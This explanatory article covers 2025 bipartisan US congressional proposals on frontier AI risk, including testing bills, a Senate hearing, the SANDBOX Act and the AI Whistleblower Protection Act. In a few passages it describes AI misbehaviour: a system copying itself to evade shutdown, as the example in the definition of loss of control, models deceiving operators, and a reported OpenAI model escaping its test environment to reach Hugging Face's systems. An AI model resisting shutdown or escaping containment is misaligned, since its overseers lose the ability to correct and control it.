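# Bipartisan proposals in the US Congress on advanced AI risk in 2025

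## How Congress handles a bill, and what it had tried on AI risk before 2025

In 2025, several small groups of Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress proposed measures against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The White House and most congressional leaders talked about AI mainly as a race with China. By December 2026, the most demanding proposal, mandatory federal testing of frontier models, was still in committee, but two narrower measures that bind only the government had become law.

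### Terms that recur in the bills

**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of harm on a national or global scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of a country's power grid. When senators discussed it in 2023 and 2024, their usual example was a model giving a terrorist group significant help in making a pathogen to use as a weapon. This is misuse, in which the model does what its user wants and the user intends harm.

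**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company might try to shut down a system that manages its computers, and the system might copy itself to a server the company cannot reach. This can happen without any user intending harm, so a law against misuse may not address it. Much of the difference between the bills is in how they treat loss of control.

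An **evaluation** is a structured test of a model for dangerous abilities or behavior. Testers might ask a model to plan the production of a nerve agent, then compare the result with what they could do without the model.

A **compute threshold** is the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies. Most federal texts before 2025 set it at 10^26 operations. One 2024 Senate bill also defined a large data center as one able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical maximum, such a center would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but in practice it would take longer because no center runs at its maximum. A threshold is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply. But it measures computation rather than danger, and better training methods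 can produce the same abilities with less computation.

**Model weights** are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission, so a developer cannot take back weights that it has published for download or that have been stolen.

### From introduction to law

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber then refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. AI touches many subjects, so a broad AI bill can go to several committees. LegiScan's page on the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists seven House committees that received the bill.

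The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides what happens next. If the chair favors the bill, they can schedule a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Otherwise, the chair can leave it off the agenda. Most bills stop at this point without a recorded vote and lapse when the two-year Congress ends.

A bill can also stall after a committee marks it up. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a rewritten version of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, which would have given the government's AI testing office a basis in statute, according to LegiScan. The full Senate never voted on it.

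A simple majority passes a bill in each chamber, but the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before that vote. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party for most legislation. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement. The two chambers must then agree on identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

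Few bills get through this process on their own. Sponsors of small measures often try to attach them to legislation that Congress passes every year, above all the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. A measure inside the NDAA needs no separate floor time, and members who dislike it seldom reject the whole defense bill because of it. The two AI measures that became law took this route. Leaders also use it for contentious measures. In November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to override state AI laws, according to the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

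Because so few bills reach a vote, observers often judge support by counting cosponsors, the members who formally add their names to someone else's bill. The count shows how many members are willing to be publicly associated with the proposal, but it is poor evidence of much else. Signing is easy and does not oblige anyone to vote for the bill or to press a chair for a markup. A short list is even harder to interpret, because members who would vote yes may not have heard of the bill, and some sponsors hold back names to keep the two parties in balance. A long list does not help much if the committee chair is not on it.

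### A license for advanced AI

The first significant bipartisan plan came from Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who then led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. They announced it on September 8, 2023, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The plan was a one-page outline, not a bill.

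Under the outline, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, Congress would create an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The outline gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example of a general-purpose model. To hold a license, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. People harmed by an AI system could sue its maker. Export controls would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China and Russia.

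Besides catastrophe, the same page deals with election interference, sexual deepfakes, children's safety and a right to human review of automated decisions. It does not mention loss of control. Blumenthal argued for it at a hearing the following week by comparing AI with other industries. He told colleagues who thought existing law sufficient that general safety rules had never removed the need for specific rules on cars and medical devices. He also argued that Congress had waited too long to act on social media. He hoped to present legislation by the end of 2023, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his Senate office. The pair's bill for mandatory federal testing came in September 2025, two years after the hearing. By then, President Trump had turned away from his predecessor's "safety-centered approach", as FedScoop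 called it in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

### Four extreme risks

In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine proposed a narrower plan in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to the four senators then preparing a general plan for AI legislation. The letter acknowledged disinformation, fraud, bias and job losses but focused on AI's potential to help people with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The four signers conceded that a determined person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it for people without expertise.

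Their framework would apply to future models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering. It had three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power would report it and check who their customers were.
- **Development.** Developers would notify an oversight body before training began, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft.
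- **Deployment.** Developers would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before release. A low-risk model might receive a license for open release, a riskier one only for vetted customers.

The senators did not choose who should run this, but suggested a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extreme danger from AI, welcomed the plan but thought it covered only half the problem. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that highly capable autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them, because their behavior is hard to predict and control. The senators Romney's group had written to published their report in May 2024. It "largely sidestepped" the threat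 to humanity, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney complained to Roll Call that the United States had still taken no regulatory action on such dangers.

The four senators, with the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill on December 19, 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, added radiological weapons to the list of risks and settled on the Commerce Department, where it would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The license was gone. In its place the bill had a procedure that put more of the work on the developer:

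1. The office designs an evaluation. It measures how far a model raises the danger above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without access to such a model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model before release and sends in the results.
3. The head of the office may open a review, which must end within 90 days.
4. If the review finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, the head of the office may prohibit release. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

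A developer that knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. But the office would not have to review any new model, and developers could release any model it did not prohibit. The announcement from Senator Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the evaluation a "take-home test" and promised a presumption of approval.

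MIRI's objection had little effect on the text. The bill expressly barred the office from requiring tests for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The evaluation would not have covered a model's attempts to escape its operators' control unless they also posed one of those risks. Beyond those tests, the office would only have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years and reported to Congress.

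The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and got no further. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists four cosponsors: one Republican, two Democrats and an independent. That number is almost no guide to opinion in the Senate, because the Congress had only about two weeks left. Romney, who was retiring, presented the bill as a starting point for the incoming administration. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* as defunct, and there is no sign that the remaining sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Moran was still on the Commerce Committee that year, but Ted Cruz of Texas now chaired it, according to a published hearing record (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

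### A testing role for the Energy Department

Loss of control did appear in another 2024 bill, which was mainly about science funding. In July, Joe Manchin, the West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate Energy Committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed spending $2.4 billion a year for five years on AI at the Department of Energy. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest computers and the program that maintains US nuclear warheads, so it has the computers to test large models and staff with the clearance to judge whether a model's answers about weapons are correct.

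The Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* included a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. The department would list dangers, including seven that the bill specified. Most of the seven concerned weapons, malware and classified information. Two others were an AI system's ability to deceive a human operator or act against the operator's goals, and its ability to act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The bill also defined "alignment", the research field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

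The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) placed no duty on private developers to submit a model. AGORA's entry classes it as applying mainly to government and, like the Romney bill, as defunct. Of these two Senate bills, only the Romney bill could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but it did not test for loss of control, which the Energy Department bill covered. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would combine both features, with compulsory testing at the Energy Department.

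### The position in early 2025

Until January 2025, the closest thing to a federal rule on frontier models was an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed developers to inform the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report them. It also told the Energy Department to build tools to assess whether models could help with weapons. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Republicans now controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and chaired every committee.

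Federal testing continued, but only with companies that agreed to it. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department, was responsible for the testing and had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Congress had never established the institute in law, so the department could change its name and mission without a vote. In June 2025 the department did both, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later, members of Congress were still circulating a draft that would establish CAISI in law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

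## The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025 and the case for light regulation

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. All four witnesses were technology executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Lisa Su of AMD, which designs AI chips; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists 22 of the committee's 28 members as present.

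Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said in his opening statement that Congress could follow America's history of "entrepreneurial freedom" or adopt Europe's "command and control policies". He promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies test products without following every existing rule. He also wanted to prevent "needless state overregulation", and soon tried to do so through a ban on state AI laws. He called even government guidance documents on best practices "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

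### Approval before release

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the European Union's would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, then talked mostly about chips, data and winning customers. Su agreed. Smith warned against "preapproval requirements", including at the state level. Intrator objected to a patchwork of rules rather than to approval itself.

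Cruz asked Altman about requiring government approval of AI systems before release, and Altman called the idea disastrous. Some coverage reported instead that he had said this about making developers vet their systems. Later in the hearing John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked only about voluntary testing, and Altman told him that testing by outsiders was a critical part of OpenAI's process.

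Cruz's example was a California bill, SB 1047, which he said would have created a "DMV for AI model registration" and had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the state legislature passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. According to the blogger Zvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the bill would have required developers of frontier models to tell the state about them, share their safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Those requirements are real burdens, but they would not have let the government decide whether a model could be released.

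Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told Cruz that he knew of nobody on the committee proposing European-style approval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but he feared that policy could go too far. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust a plane without testing it themselves. The comparison does not help the case against approval, because the federal government certifies airliners before they carry passengers.

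Schatz's description fit what committee members said that day, but some senators had previously proposed requiring federal approval. Hawley and Blumenthal, who were not on the committee, had proposed licenses in 2023, and their 2025 testing bill would go to Cruz's committee. Jerry Moran, who had joined Romney in proposing licenses for frontier models a year earlier, used his time at the hearing to ask about data privacy, cybersecurity and rural internet access.

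The witnesses were less united on technical standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing office. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He worried about governments setting standards before the industry had worked out good ones. Cruz said "standards" was often a code word for regulation. But Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, argued that other countries would write their own standards if the United States did not, and he thought adopting some was consistent with a light touch.

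### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Two years earlier, in May 2023, Altman had testified before the Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. He proposed an American or global agency to grant and revoke licenses for powerful AI systems, as the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, recalled. Altman also told senators that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

Altman's 2025 answer is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal, because requiring a license before a model's release is a form of prior approval. In 2025 he no longer called for a regulator that could block a release, but he still accepted "guardrails", agreed with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and wanted a single federal framework. In written answers after the hearing, he praised OpenAI's work with the AI Safety Institute as a model for "voluntary partnership".

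Altman's only explanation was that he had become more afraid of excessive rules "as I have learned more about how the world works". Zvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a changed political mood. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, an introduction to the hearing for Tech Policy Press, also noted that industry leaders had shifted their stance. We cannot tell from the testimony which explanation is right. But OpenAI had more to lose from a regulator by 2025, since ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users and the company was starting a $500 billion construction program that it had announced alongside Trump. No senator at the hearing reminded Altman of his earlier proposal.

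### How often catastrophic risk came up

In about three hours, no senator directly asked about mass casualties or loss of control. Four came near:

- Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet" knowing the witnesses were in charge. More seriously, he said that a group other than a government could win the AI race and wield more power than anyone else.
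- Klobuchar quoted a columnist's remark that nobody could know whether AI was leading to "heaven or hell". The dangers she then named were scams and people who want to do harm.
- Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wanted to make sure that technology "does not take over the human", then asked about OpenAI's corporate structure.
- John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Altman to address people's worries about "the singularity", a term for the point at which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly.

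Of the senators' questions, Fetterman's came closest to addressing loss of control. Altman replied that AI systems would help create their successors and would be capable of things "we cannot quite wrap our heads around". He recommended humility and some caution, and Fetterman did not ask what that caution should involve.

Only Smith named specific catastrophes. He said that chip export rules should prevent anyone from using a model to create a pandemic, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon.

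Nobody at the hearing asked about Altman's prediction, in his written statement, that OpenAI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) during Trump's time in office. He loosely defined AGI as a system able to tackle complex problems at a human level in many fields, and added that it would bring new risks and had to be safe.

Senators asked harder questions in writing after the hearing. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether Congress should ban "superhuman persuasion" by AI. Altman described OpenAI's guardrails but did not say yes or no. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still kept to the safety commitments it had made to the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Altman confirmed the Seoul commitments, but on those made to the Biden administration he said only that the company prioritized safety.

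Zvi concluded that most of Congress had no interest in the danger, though he expected that to change. The hearing is weak evidence for such a broad claim because its subject was competition, each senator had about five minutes, and even Moran, who had sponsored a bill on extreme risks, did not raise them. The hearing does show that a senator in 2025 could discuss frontier AI at length without feeling obliged to mention catastrophe.

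### Cruz's argument and the replies to it

Cruz's main model for light regulation was the early internet. In the 1990s Congress deregulated telecommunications and, in 1998, barred new internet taxes. Cruz said the tax ban was for ten years, but it was initially for three, and Congress later extended it. He said that by 2000 the country had seen five straight years of record productivity gains and investment growth. The comparison supports light regulation because nobody in 1995 could have predicted all the internet's uses, and a regulator that had to approve each new one would probably have blocked some of the best.

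One reply to Cruz came from Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a fellow Republican, who asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman said. Like Cruz, Moreno did not want to overregulate, but he also did not want to repeat the failure to protect children. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted Altman as saying that government should "respond very quickly as the problems emerge", and objected that biased algorithms were already hurting people. Waiting for problems to emerge works if people can repair the damage afterward, so the objection is stronger for catastrophic risks such as an engineered pandemic, where a quick response could still come after many deaths.

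Cruz cited Europe as a warning. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 percent larger. European companies received only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups. Altman added that OpenAI often announces products that are "not available in the EU" because of the long process before release there. If each delay lasts months, Europeans are always using older tools.

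The growth figures are weaker evidence than Cruz suggested, because he attributed almost all of the gap to technology and shale drilling, and European technology rules had nothing to do with shale. Smith also pointed to a drawback of doing nothing. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so most large American companies apply Europe's at home because one system is cheaper than two. Smith told Young, "You must do something," but endorsed a lightweight approach.

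Cruz's most important reason for light regulation was China. All four witnesses thought America was ahead, but not by much. Altman said the lead in models was "not a huge amount of time", and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, put it at about six months. Su thought China was catching up in chips. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78 percent of people live outside both America and China. He cited Huawei, the Chinese company whose telephone networks were hard to replace once countries had installed them. On this view, a rule that delays American models by a few months could have effects lasting decades, including foreign dependence on systems the Chinese government can influence.

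Schatz answered that the country needed "to understand what we are racing for", which to him included American values as well as market share. The race argument also leaves out the risk that a company loses control of its own model, which American companies face whether or not a Chinese company is six months behind. Cruz could answer that slowing American companies would only let a less careful developer reach the same problem first, but that depends on how long a particular rule would delay them, and nobody at the hearing tried to estimate it.

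Cruz's last argument was that rules modeled on Biden's policies would burden startups with compliance costs. He said companies that supported such "paternalism" were foolish. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions in revenue, so a rule it dislikes may still protect it from competitors. Intrator argued similarly in his written testimony that uncertain and conflicting state rules fall hardest on newer companies like CoreWeave.

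This is a good argument against rules that cover every developer, but a weaker one against a bill like Romney's, whose compute threshold would have exempted nearly every startup.

### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced the promised bill on September 10, 2025, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2750* (2025) records. Its short name, the SANDBOX Act, stands for the Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Normalization and Diffusion by Oversight and Experimentation Act. It would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, in charge of a waiver program. The process would run as follows:

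1. **Application.** A company that develops or deploys AI asks OSTP to waive or modify federal regulations that stand in the way of a product. Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) quotes language covering "enforcement, licensing, or authorization requirements". A company with a diagnostic tool, for example, might ask to offer it to patients before finishing a required federal review.
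2. **Risk review.** Reviewers consider whether the product poses a risk to health and safety, a risk of economic damage or a risk of unfair or deceptive practices. In return for the waiver, the company agrees to reduce the risks.
3. **Decision.** OSTP sends the request to the agencies responsible for the rules, and some deadlines are as short as 90 days, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750* (2025).
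4. **Duration.** A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it for a total of up to ten. The whole program ends after 12 years.
5. **Reporting.** OSTP tells Congress each year how many applications it received and approved, and what benefits or harms followed.

Cruz's summary of the bill also asked Congress to make successful waivers permanent, according to aggregoctt's *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he cited as precedents Utah, which had opened a sandbox to all industries in 2021, and the more than fifty countries that had used sandboxes for financial services. Trump's AI Action Plan had endorsed sandboxes that July. In statements that Cruz's committee collected in *WTAS*, the chip designer Arm backed the bill because a clear waiver process would reduce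 uncertainty, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called sandboxes potentially valuable.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, called Cruz's sandbox bill a "sweetheart deal for Big Tech CEOs" and warned that companies that donate to Trump could get easier rules than small startups, according to The Verge Today's *Senator ted cruz ai sandbox bill*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, feared that the bill would extend Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" attitude to the law. Both groups objected that OSTP could overrule the agencies that normally enforce the rules. Their criticism makes Cruz's argument about small companies a reason to oppose his own bill, because a large company is better placed to lobby the White House for a waiver.

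Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. He said courts would still apply consumer protection, negligence and copyright law, and "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." That answers the claim that waivers would put companies above the law. It is less reassuring about catastrophic harm, because a lawsuit comes after the injury and the damages could exceed what a company could pay.

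The bill would do little about catastrophic risk. "Health and safety" is broad enough to cover a product that might kill many people, but the review has no separate category for weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It would also apply only to companies that want a waiver. In 2025 no federal rule required developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, so they would have had no testing rule to ask OSTP to waive and no reason to disclose those dangers through the program.

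BillTrack50 (2025) listed only Cruz as a sponsor. The bill went to his own committee, but as of May 2026 Legisletter showed no action on it since the day he introduced it.

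## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On May 15, 2025, a week after the Senate Commerce hearing, members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers to the government or to their own managers. It avoided most of Cruz's objections to regulation because it would not require a company to test a model, register it or wait for approval before releasing it.

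Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Senate version, S. 1792. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five original cosponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists one original cosponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, and its text matches the Senate bill's.

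### OpenAI's exit contracts and the "right to warn"

The bill grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024, the press reported that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, former employees who signed could not have criticized OpenAI indefinitely, even by repeating public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

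A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it covers illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

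Grassley's office had meanwhile obtained a different complaint that whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive any whistleblower reward, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley wrote to Altman about them in 2024, and *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, gave such contracts as the reason for the bill.

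The two complaints needed different remedies. Securities law already protected people who reported securities violations, so the problem in that complaint was a contract that allegedly impeded such reports. The signers of the open letter wanted protection for people who reported dangers that involved no violation of the law.

The United States has no general whistleblower law that would protect AI workers. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, but workers at private companies depend on statutes that each cover a particular industry or kind of wrongdoing. Congress passed several of these after disasters, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. Broader protection has some precedent in private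 industry, since railroad workers can already report hazardous conditions.

### What a worker could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays them for work. It has no compute threshold or exemption for small companies, so it would apply to a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as to OpenAI. Its definition of AI is also broad, though it excludes common products that contain some AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

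Workers would have protection for reporting either of two things:

- **An AI security vulnerability** is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially" let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An unprotected server that holds a frontier model's weights would qualify.
- **An AI violation** is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It is also any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

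The second half of the definition of an AI violation fills the gap that the open letter described. It requires both a danger and a failure to deal with it properly, though a worker need only reasonably believe that both exist. The standard for reporting weak security is lower, because the worker has to show only that a lapse could allow a theft, not that the theft would be dangerous.

The bill does not mention loss of control, but its wording is broad enough to cover some cases. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government. The bill would give that employee a good claim to protection. Bullock and Arnold expect that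 it would not protect reports of highly speculative harms, so an employee who reported a general fear that some future system might escape human control would have a weak claim.

A worker could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or a congressional committee. Inside the company, the worker could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill also protects testimony and other help with official investigations. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, advocacy groups or the public.

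### Complaints, remedies and waivers

A worker who suffers retaliation would start at the Labor Department and might end up in court:

1. **Complaint.** The worker files with the Secretary of Labor under the procedure that already covers airline workers, which allows 90 days. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.
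2. **Court.** If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The basic time limits are six years from the retaliation and three years from when the worker learned, or should have learned, the key facts. No suit can come after ten years.
3. **Relief.** A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The department or the court can add other remedies.

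Only a worker who has already complained to the Labor Department can sue, so someone who misses the 90-day deadline for that complaint would probably also lose the right to sue, even within the six-year limit.

The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, Sayidali and colleagues report. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, she would first have to show that her objections amounted to a protected report and played some part in the firing. The company would then have to produce strong evidence in its defense.

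No contract, including an agreement to send disputes to private arbitration, could waive the rights in the bill. An employee could therefore sign OpenAI's 2024 terms and still take concerns to Congress. But a company could continue to forbid public criticism, which the bill does not protect. It is also unclear whether the bill would have helped Kokotajlo keep his equity, because he put it at risk by refusing to sign a contract, while the bill prohibits retaliation for making a report.

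### An ignored test result

Suppose an engineer at a California AI company runs a routine evaluation and finds that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The engineer thinks such attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Eager to match a competitor, the company adds safeguards that the engineer considers easy to bypass and releases the model. The engineer complains to a manager, who does nothing. The engineer then reports the result to a House committee, and the company fires the engineer.

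Bullock and Arnold use a similar case, except that their company also misrepresents its test results in public. Even then, they consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law and doubt that the employee would have any recourse. The federal law that protects people who report dangers covers only government employees. California's main whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking, and no federal rule required the company to act on its test results.

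California has since enacted another law, SB 53, which protects some reports of danger from frontier models. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below that, so the engineer would have to argue that the attacks could kill or injure more than 50 people. Even then, the engineer might not qualify, because late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

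Under the federal bill, the engineer would have a much stronger case. The test result is specific, the possible damage is substantial, and the engineer could reasonably believe that weak safeguards were not an appropriate response. The manager and the committee are both permitted recipients. If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and got the job back after 18 months, double back pay would come to $900,000 before interest.

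The model would still be on the market. Neither the committee nor any agency would have to look into the report, and the Labor Department would examine the firing but not the model. If the engineer had gone to a newspaper instead, the bill would not have protected them.

### Objections and replies

Companies have said little against the bill in public. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial pushback from industry by June 2025, and noted that even commentators wary of regulation, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted well to similar bills. They attributed this to how little such a law demands, since a company complies by not retaliating against whistleblowers. Obernolte's sponsorship fits that explanation, because he was also leading the House attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

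The most serious concern is that a law that was too broad could let a disgruntled employee hand valuable trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company. It also protects only a "lawful act", so it does not excuse theft. This reply is convincing for reports to a law enforcement agency that keeps files confidential, but less so for reports to Congress, where any of the 535 members can receive a report and may make it public.

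Some of the definitions are vague. Sayidali and colleagues answer that "substantial and specific" has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But that history does not clarify "appropriately respond". No federal standard defines an appropriate response to a dangerous evaluation, so an employer could not know in advance what would satisfy a court. The uncertainty mostly affects employers, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief. It would shrink if Congress set safety standards for frontier models.

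The bill also overlaps with existing law, since securities law may already protect an employee who reports that a company misled investors about its AI. Bullock and Arnold see value in a uniform rule for the whole industry. The bill does not displace state laws, so workers could use whichever law was stronger. The overlap is a minor drawback if an engineer would otherwise have to work out which statute applies before deciding whether to speak.

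Protection from punishment may not be enough to persuade people to come forward. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, and Bullock and Arnold call that program highly successful. Grassley's bill offers no such reward. A researcher with millions of dollars in equity and a career in a small industry might still keep quiet.

### Progress by December 2026

Support for the bill grew after its introduction, but mostly outside the committees that controlled it. Later in 2025, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, endorsed it in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and chair of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The bill had gone to Cassidy's committee because it is employment law, so Grassley,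 who chairs the Judiciary Committee, could not schedule a markup himself.

According to BillTrack50, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, later joined the Senate bill, giving it three Republican and four Democratic sponsors. The House bill gained six more cosponsors, five of them Democrats and the other John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China. But in June 2026 only one of the 23 members of Cassidy's committee had signed on to the Senate bill, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no activity on that bill after its referral.

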